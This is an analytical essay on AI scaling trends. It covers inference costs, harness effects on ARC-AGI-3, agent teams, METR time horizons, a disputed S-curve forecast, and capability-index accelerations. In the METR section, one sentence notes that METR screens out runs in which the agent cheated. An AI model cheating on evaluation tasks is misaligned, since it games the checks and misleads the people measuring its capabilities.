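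The cost of getting the best available result can rise quickly while the price of any given result falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time. In their March 2026 revision, the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, if running today's best model on a test costs $100, getting the same score in a year will cost $10 to $20, but running the best model of that time on the same test will cost $300 to $1,800.

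Better AI accounts for only part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about threefold a year to algorithmic progress, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and looking only at open-weight models to remove most of the effect of competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more exact figure of 3.22-fold for science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and cautions that it is based on a few open models over a short period. The rate of decline also varies with difficulty. Prices for the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

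Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that, at a constant price, scores on science questions would have risen about half as fast. Progress in maths and coding depended much less on higher spending, perhaps because RL improved those skills without always requiring longer answers. Their analysis is broader than Ord's, with 93 models for the science questions, and it suggests that extra spending explains a large part of recent progress on some tests, but far from all of it.

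The ARC puzzles show how quickly an expensive result can become affordable. In a January 2025 Forethought essay, Ord assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year and guessed that AI would exceed o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% for roughly $12 per puzzle. Even using a low estimate of $3,000 per puzzle for o3, the cost fell 250-fold in one year. Costs probably fell less on less popular tasks, because developers had time to prepare for this famous test.

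By then, the most expensive runs were on harder tests. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, cost between $17,000 and $50,000 in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The set has several dozen games, so the model cost hundreds of dollars per game. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 for each game they completed.

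### More thinking or better memory?

On the same test, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses, which makes the harness's contribution unusually easy to see. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
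|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, maximum effort scored 27 points higher than no reasoning and cost about half as much. This is probably because the price covers a whole game, and a model that works out the rules early needs fewer moves. At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human in 96% of levels. So raising the effort setting does not always raise the cost, at least when the model must take many steps.

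Better memory improved Astra's score more than any amount of extra thinking did. At maximum effort, switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Low scores under the standard harness were therefore due as much to lost information as to any weakness in the model.

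Other developers have improved scores with still more software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which can use a separate program to build and test a working model of a game's rules before planning moves. In July 2026, Tycho scored 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $119 each. Five days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a record score of 30.2% by that model on the official test. The gap exaggerates the value of the software, because developers can study the public games as much as they like.

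With the Provider Adapter, extra effort barely changed Astra's score, but only because the score was already close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 likewise scored 97.5% on the original ARC puzzles at both effort levels tested. Returns also diminish on tests where models have more room to improve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that a model's score curve typically flattens as thinking time grows, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. Each model seems to have its own S-curve for inference, and more tokens alone cannot take it past that curve's ceiling.

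### Where adding agents stops helping

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment on teams of agents. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so each team member got fewer steps than a single agent. The table shows averages across models, and some of the lowest scores are calculated from percentage changes.

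| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing real software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents performed about the same as single agents on average across tasks (−0.3%). They did well at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team with a coordinator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

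Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is only a rough guide. Teams of agents brought a small gain on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%, and almost none on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. Their full statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, and a much simpler one that uses only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36%. How well the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than any fixed threshold.

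Earlier research often made teams of agents look better by comparing them with one quick answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and a result for several attempts was also available. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over several attempts. In one study, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, would have scored 74.7%, so the debate used extra computation and lowered accuracy.

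Even that vote had a much smaller budget than the debate. If each of K agents reads the others' previous answers in every round after the first, a debate of T rounds uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in an attempt, with the question making up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and r at 0.5, k is 20, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among 20 attempts, which is usually harder to beat than a vote among five.

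When all the agents start with the same information, talking to each other can help them use it but cannot add to it. A single model with a longer chain of reasoning may use it better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested this with three model families on questions that require several linked facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents did at least as well as teams. Passing work between agents also risks losing details that a single model would still have in its context.

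Debate can turn right answers into wrong ones as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models each round with two constant probabilities. Suppose a wrong agent has a 30% chance of becoming right and a right agent a 10% chance of becoming wrong. If p is the share of agents that are right, one round changes it by

0.3 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p

A round adds 10 percentage points when p is 50% and removes 6 when p is 90%. The break-even point is 75%, and further rounds move the group closer to it. Real agents' probabilities will not be constant like this, but the calculation shows why a team that helped a weak model could hold back a stronger one.

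Larger teams face similar problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which performance levelled off or fell as the number of agents grew. The explanations include agents repeating each other's work, too little variety among them and growing coordination overhead.

These experiments mostly involved small teams, and Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents. The experiments also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, which tests whether a team is efficient. A company in a hurry might choose an inefficient team that finishes in an hour over a single agent that takes all day. A team may also be worthwhile when more tokens no longer improve a single agent's results.

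### Are agents a separate curve?

Agents depend heavily on the reliability of the underlying model. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% per step, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so a modest improvement from pretraining or RL can look like a large jump in what agents can do.

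The results from Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. More capable models did better across all the arrangements, while the number of agents had no clear effect of its own. The harness also contributes, as GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gain shows, but much of that gain came from no longer discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a developer can make that fix only once. Software that lets agents run tests and correct their own mistakes may have more room to improve, though it also works better with a model that can diagnose them.

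Inference compute is a distinct scaling method because it has its own input, the compute used on each task, and returns that diminish for any given model. Agents seem to be mainly a way to apply that compute to longer tasks, with some extra gains from the harness. If both pretraining and RL slowed down, progress in agents would probably slow soon afterwards, and treating agents as a fully separate successor to them would hide that risk.

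## The claim that AI progress passed its inflection point in June 2025

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete, so it reflects the combined effect of pretraining, RL, inference compute and the harness. In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that curve was right, the horizon of the best agents could double only once more after that date, unless a breakthrough started a new curve.

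### From human working time to a doubling time

METR gives an agent six attempts at every task in its suite, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It checks for runs in which the agent cheated, and then fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and p is 50%.

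tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, but the rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so people who already know the work would probably be faster.

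METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which has shortened considerably since METR's first estimate. The last column below is calculated from the doubling times.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, METR's first estimate | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
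| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's revised data, up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The second and third rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The fourth comes from *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, which gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for it.

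There is little sign that changes to the tests distorted the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement carries a model across that whole range. GPT-4 was near the start of the range in 2023, and o3 was well past the end by April 2025. If models had kept improving at the same underlying rate, growth should therefore have slowed in 2025, but it sped up.

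### An S-curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, by release date, of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve in 2025, which by their account put the inflection point far in the future.

The two groups reached such different answers partly because Ge and colleagues had newer data and partly because they measured error differently. METR's trend line minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Under their method, predicting 9 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 counts the same as predicting 142 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137, even though the first prediction is off by more than a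 factor of two and the second by less than 4%.

The most recent models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve. That is defensible if one cares mainly about recent progress, but it leaves very few data points for locating a bend.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the units are minutes, as the sizes suggest, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. METR never fitted its line to minimise that kind of error, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They also tested their curve only on the models they had fitted it to, because there were too few to hold any back. They give the inflection point to the day, without an error bar.

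An inflection point also depends on the scale, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI capability has no good scale. On METR's logarithmic axis, a logistic curve bends downwards from the start, so it has no inflection point. It has a ceiling on both linear and logarithmic axes, so a ceiling is a better thing to test for than an inflection point.

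A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's first time horizon for o3, from April 2025, was 92 minutes (a later one was 110), and Grok 4 reached 110 minutes in July. A straight line between 92 and 110 gives 103 minutes for 6 June, so the curve's ceiling should be about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. This estimate is rough, but later models exceeded it by far more than its likely error.

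### Horizons measured since

| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 12 |

The figures for the two Claude models are from Cotra. For GPT-6 Astra, Faisal reports only that it can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which appears in the table as 40 hours.

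METR published its horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more than seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, so a model outside their data had probably passed the ceiling before the paper came out. That single noisy estimate could have been a fluke, but METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, published 11 days after the preprint, starts at 5.3 hours, well above the 3.4-hour ceiling.

The trend doesn't bend either. The increase from 103 minutes in June 2025 to 40 hours is about four and a half doublings in at most 17 and a half months, or less than four months per doubling.

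These comparisons hold even if METR's human times are badly wrong, as long as they are all wrong by the same factor. If every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, both the ceiling and the later horizons would double, and GPT-6 Astra would still be at 12 times the ceiling predicted by the simple S-curve.

### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it tries to explain why growth looked exponential. It splits the time horizon into two parts:

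h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

In this formula, b is base capability (what the model can do without reasoning training) and r is reasoning capability. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals 1, so only base capability counts.

They multiply the two parts because reasoning needs a good base model and greatly improves it. On their account, base capability grew quickly until around 2023, then flattened because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning kept the total growing. In their fit, base capability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The second date was a forecast, more than six months after the newest model in the data.

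They also proved a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply. It treats a simplified case in which k methods have equally steep curves, with midpoints spaced a fixed time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1.

At first, all k methods grow almost exponentially. Each multiplies capability by e (about 2.7) per unit of time, so the total grows like e^(kx). Once the first method passes its midpoint, it contributes almost nothing more, and growth comes from the other k − 1. The same happens at each later midpoint. After the last one, capability is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

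Suppose there are three methods and the horizon doubles every 4 months while all three are growing. It will double every 6 months once the first method has flattened and every 12 months once the second has, and it will stop growing once the third has.

During the middle phase, the horizon's percentage growth rate keeps falling, although the horizon gains more hours per month for much of that time. Ge and colleagues call this phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds faster than ordinary exponential growth, but they acknowledge the falling rate when they say that the base of the exponential shrinks as each method plateaus.

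The theorem also assumes that every method contributes from the beginning, even before anyone has invented it. With a fixed list of methods, the growth rate can only fall. The formula fitted to METR's data is more realistic, because its reasoning term starts at 1 and can speed up growth when it takes effect. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, and Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, mainly in programming and maths. A list of methods that keeps growing could produce that pattern, but the theorem can't produce it with any choice of k or α.

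This two-part model was harder to test than the simple S-curve because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that. Starting from 103 minutes in June 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 6 hours in July 2026. By then both parts of the model had passed their midpoints, so each could at most double again. Even on the most generous assumptions, the model's maximum horizon is about 25 hours.

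GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours exceeds that, but less decisively than it exceeds 3.4 hours. A result at this length could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the forecasts separated only five months ago. METR's November update does report that the exponential trend continues.

The idea that base capability had flattened for good also now looks wrong. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, around the time the preprint appeared, and Anthropic's had never stopped falling for long. The model's first factor had therefore started growing again, so a single S-curve was too simple to describe it.

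### Why METR finds recent models hard to measure

If a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. METR's early 2026 suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

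The human times are also much less certain for long tasks. In a comment on the LessWrong reanalysis, a statistician who does some work with METR estimated that it had measured human times for only about 5 of its 30 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The statistician had heard that, for a set of tasks with both measured and estimated times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

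The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update can solve part of this problem, but Cotra doubts that human time still measures difficulty once tasks take several weeks. A month-long project can usually be split among several people, while debugging a single failing test is very hard to divide. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects are collections of two-week tasks, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to keep working almost indefinitely.

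In that case, the time horizon would rise sharply without the agent becoming much more capable. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

METR's November update also includes tasks that have no automatic check. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know how far AI could speed up AI research, which takes judgment as well as coding. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

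Models have improved somewhat on these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But such ratings have no natural unit, and two are too few to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

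A different kind of slowdown claim is still possible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with figures for the real work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at 80% success, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the forecast is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

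METR says that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs, and its horizons are a poor guide to how much real work an agent can do unaided. But the two could still both be growing rapidly despite a large gap between them. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had expected, which is more relevant because it concerns growth. Four months of data from one company can't show that growth peaked in June 2025, but a similar result over two years would be important evidence of a slowdown in practical ability.

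### Two ceilings that look the same at first

Suppose two possible futures for the time horizon both start at 1 hour and double about every 4 months at first. Both follow logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 hours and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. With L as the ceiling and t in years, the horizon is

y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 8^(−t))

The 8 is there because three doublings a year multiply the horizon by eight.

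| Time | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 2 years | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 years | 84 | 339 | 512 |

Although the two ceilings differ by a factor of ten, the horizons after one year differ by only 6%, at 7.5 and 7.9 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. With errors that large, telling the two horizons apart with reasonable confidence would take over 400 independent measurements. It would take more than 30 even if the interval covered only a factor of two, and METR had only 15 leading models from almost seven years. The errors are also not independent, because every model takes many of the same tests.

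After two years, the gap is about 50%, still well inside an interval like the one for Opus 4.6. It becomes obvious only in the third year, when the curve with the lower ceiling is already more than 80% of the way to that ceiling. METR gives the same reason for not using a logistic trend. When only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

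The LessWrong reanalysis reached a similar conclusion using METR's actual data. It gave each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It then tried four curves for how ability grows over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means that growth keeps speeding up. A power law can fit either of those patterns or a slowdown, and a saturating curve levels off.

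All four curves fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic reached it in November 2027. The saturating curve almost never reached it. For a 125-year horizon, the straight line gave July 2032 and the quadratic December 2029.

The reanalysis does not support all of Ge and colleagues' case. When it estimated the power law's shape from the data, the data favoured accelerating growth over slowing growth. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes. The reanalysis then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none captured the change in slope around 2024 well.

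### How robust is the doubling time?

In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how strongly uncertainty in human completion times affects the trend. METR treats each time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

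The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On a logarithmic plot, multiplying all horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope.

ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data cannot rule out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. If those people worked twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, the longest tasks would look half as long as they should. A measured rise from 1 to 32 hours over 20 months would really have been a rise from 1 to 64 hours, with a doubling time of 3.3 months instead of 4. This error would mean METR had understated recent growth, which would not support the argument for a slowdown.

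Growth in the time horizon on checkable software tasks had not slowed by late 2026, but a stable doubling time in past data provides very little evidence about where the curve will end.

### Alexander's default forecast

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Ge and colleagues' S-curve as his prime example of a ceiling predicted too early, because the next model released after their analysis was far above the curve. He also cites the United Nations' birth-rate projections, which repeatedly showed falling rates levelling off in countries where they kept falling.

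He then asks what to expect from a trend that nobody understands. His answer is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so T is 7. The chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years.

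The choice of T is the weak point. If the trend is the faster doubling that began around 2024, T is only about two years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 50%. Alexander admits that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary and that he doesn't know what his assumed distribution means for AI. Lindy's law also applies to changes in either direction, so some of that 50% is the chance of a further speedup.

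He offers it only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. Anyone who claims to know better should have a model of what drives progress, including the growth of data centres and algorithmic progress. Ge and colleagues' model contains only release dates and a distinction between base and reasoning ability. It has no term for computing power or research effort, so it can't predict whether either ability will keep growing.

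### The narrower point about exponential forecasts

Alexander describes the S-curve as a prediction, but Ge and colleagues claimed less. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that they wanted to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". Their curve failed within weeks, but that does not make exponential forecasts any less fragile.

Suppose that by late 2026 the time horizon has reached 40 hours on a logistic curve, and that its doubling time has lengthened by 10%, too little to notice given METR's error bars. The ceiling would then be 440 hours, and the curve would reach its inflection point about 11 months later. So even if forecasters see no slowdown in the data, they can't rule out an inflection point within a year.

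METR reported that its exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That is strong evidence about how fast the horizon grew from 2019 to 2025 but weak evidence about later years, because the curves that eventually level off would have looked nearly the same as the exponential through 2025.

Ge and colleagues are also right that, if several methods contributed to past growth, an exponential forecast assumes that new methods will arrive, or old ones will produce further gains, at about the same rate as before. Their data can't show whether that will happen. They say it depends on whether there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

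## Whether overall progress slowed or sped up when the methods changed

METR's time horizon measures how AI agents do on software tasks. A capability index covers many more kinds of test, so it is better for detecting a general slowdown during the move from larger pretraining runs to RL and longer reasoning. The main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), shows a speedup that began in 2024.

### How ECI turns test scores into points

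Epoch AI calculates the index by fitting this formula to the benchmark scores of many models at once:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 73% is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test. Model B, which is newer, scores 95% on the same test and 27% on a harder one, and model C, the newest, scores 73% on the harder test. B is then 1.9 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 3.9 units above A, although the two never took the same test.

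That result depends on the slopes. If the harder test had a slope of 1.5, the second gap would shrink from 2 units to 1.3. Epoch AI can estimate a test's slope only from models with scores on that test and others, so the estimate is poor when there are few such models.

The size of a unit is arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the unit by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so that one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. New results can change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores at once. In one edition of the index o3 scores 146.8, and in another 147.1.

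The logistic formula Epoch AI chose treats the steps from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% as equal gains in capability. Under the cumulative normal curve, which fits many tests about as well, the last step would be only 69% as large as the first, so progress on a single test that looked steady under the logistic formula would seem to slow by almost a third. Most of this difference cancels out when dozens of tests overlap, because a model usually scores near the middle of some of them. The long-run trend is therefore fairly reliable, but a difference of a point or two between neighbouring models means little.

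### A faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. Epoch AI links both to reasoning models and heavier use of RL. April 2024 is a little early for that explanation, because OpenAI did not preview o1 until September 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had already raised the best score to 132 in May. But the data could not date the break to within a few months.

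Progress may have slowed in the year before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model of early April 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3, a gain of 1.5 points in 13 months. Over the next 19 months the best score rose by almost 27 points, to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Stacked S-curves would produce roughly this pattern if the next method arrived late. But the slowdown may not be real, because GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its interval runs from 115 to 133, compared with 144 to 149 for o3. If GPT-4 was weaker than its central estimate, the gain over those 13 months would be larger.

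In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four measures:

- ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data only, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that only fits past data does badly on this test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

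The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well, so the test could not distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. Nor could it show which method caused the acceleration, because heavier RL, more inference compute and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

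Epoch AI constrained six of the eight curves to be straight or to bend upwards, so they could not have shown a slowdown. The other two, which each had two separate slopes, could have shown one, but the better of them had a steeper second line.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. If that explains the result, it suggests the speedup was partly specific to the kinds of work developers trained for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. They also overlap, since ECI draws on some of the same maths tests, so their agreement is weaker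 evidence of a speedup than three independent results would be.

### One speedup at OpenAI and another at Anthropic

The trend in the best score is hard to interpret because successive records may come from different companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong. On this account, the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their progress also sped up about twofold and put Anthropic in the lead.

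Scores from Epoch AI's table support the first half of this. The rates below are calculated from the first and last models in each period.

| Company | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, March 2022 (118.6) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.3) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.3) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (152.0) | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 11.5 |
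| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.4) | 13 |

OpenAI's rate more than tripled, while Anthropic's hardly changed. OpenAI's change looks larger here than nostalgebraist's twofold, probably because rates from two endpoints are cruder than a fitted trend. Anthropic then sped up a great deal, to about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June 2026. Over roughly the same months, the best score from any company rose by only about 14 points a year, from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5, barely faster than before. One would expect this difference if Anthropic was coming from behind.

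If each company's break had a separate cause, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier's speed should have doubled twice, to four times the original trend. It hasn't, so the later break may also come from large-scale RL on reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic introduced reasoning early but scaled up the RL behind it late. That is possible, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it happened.

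### AI help as the rival explanation

The more common explanation is that Anthropic's own models, mainly coding agents, made its researchers much faster. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

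METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The published measurement behind this conclusion uses scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, and includes unreleased models. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

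When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first is correct, some of the apparent acceleration would come from a baseline that was too low.

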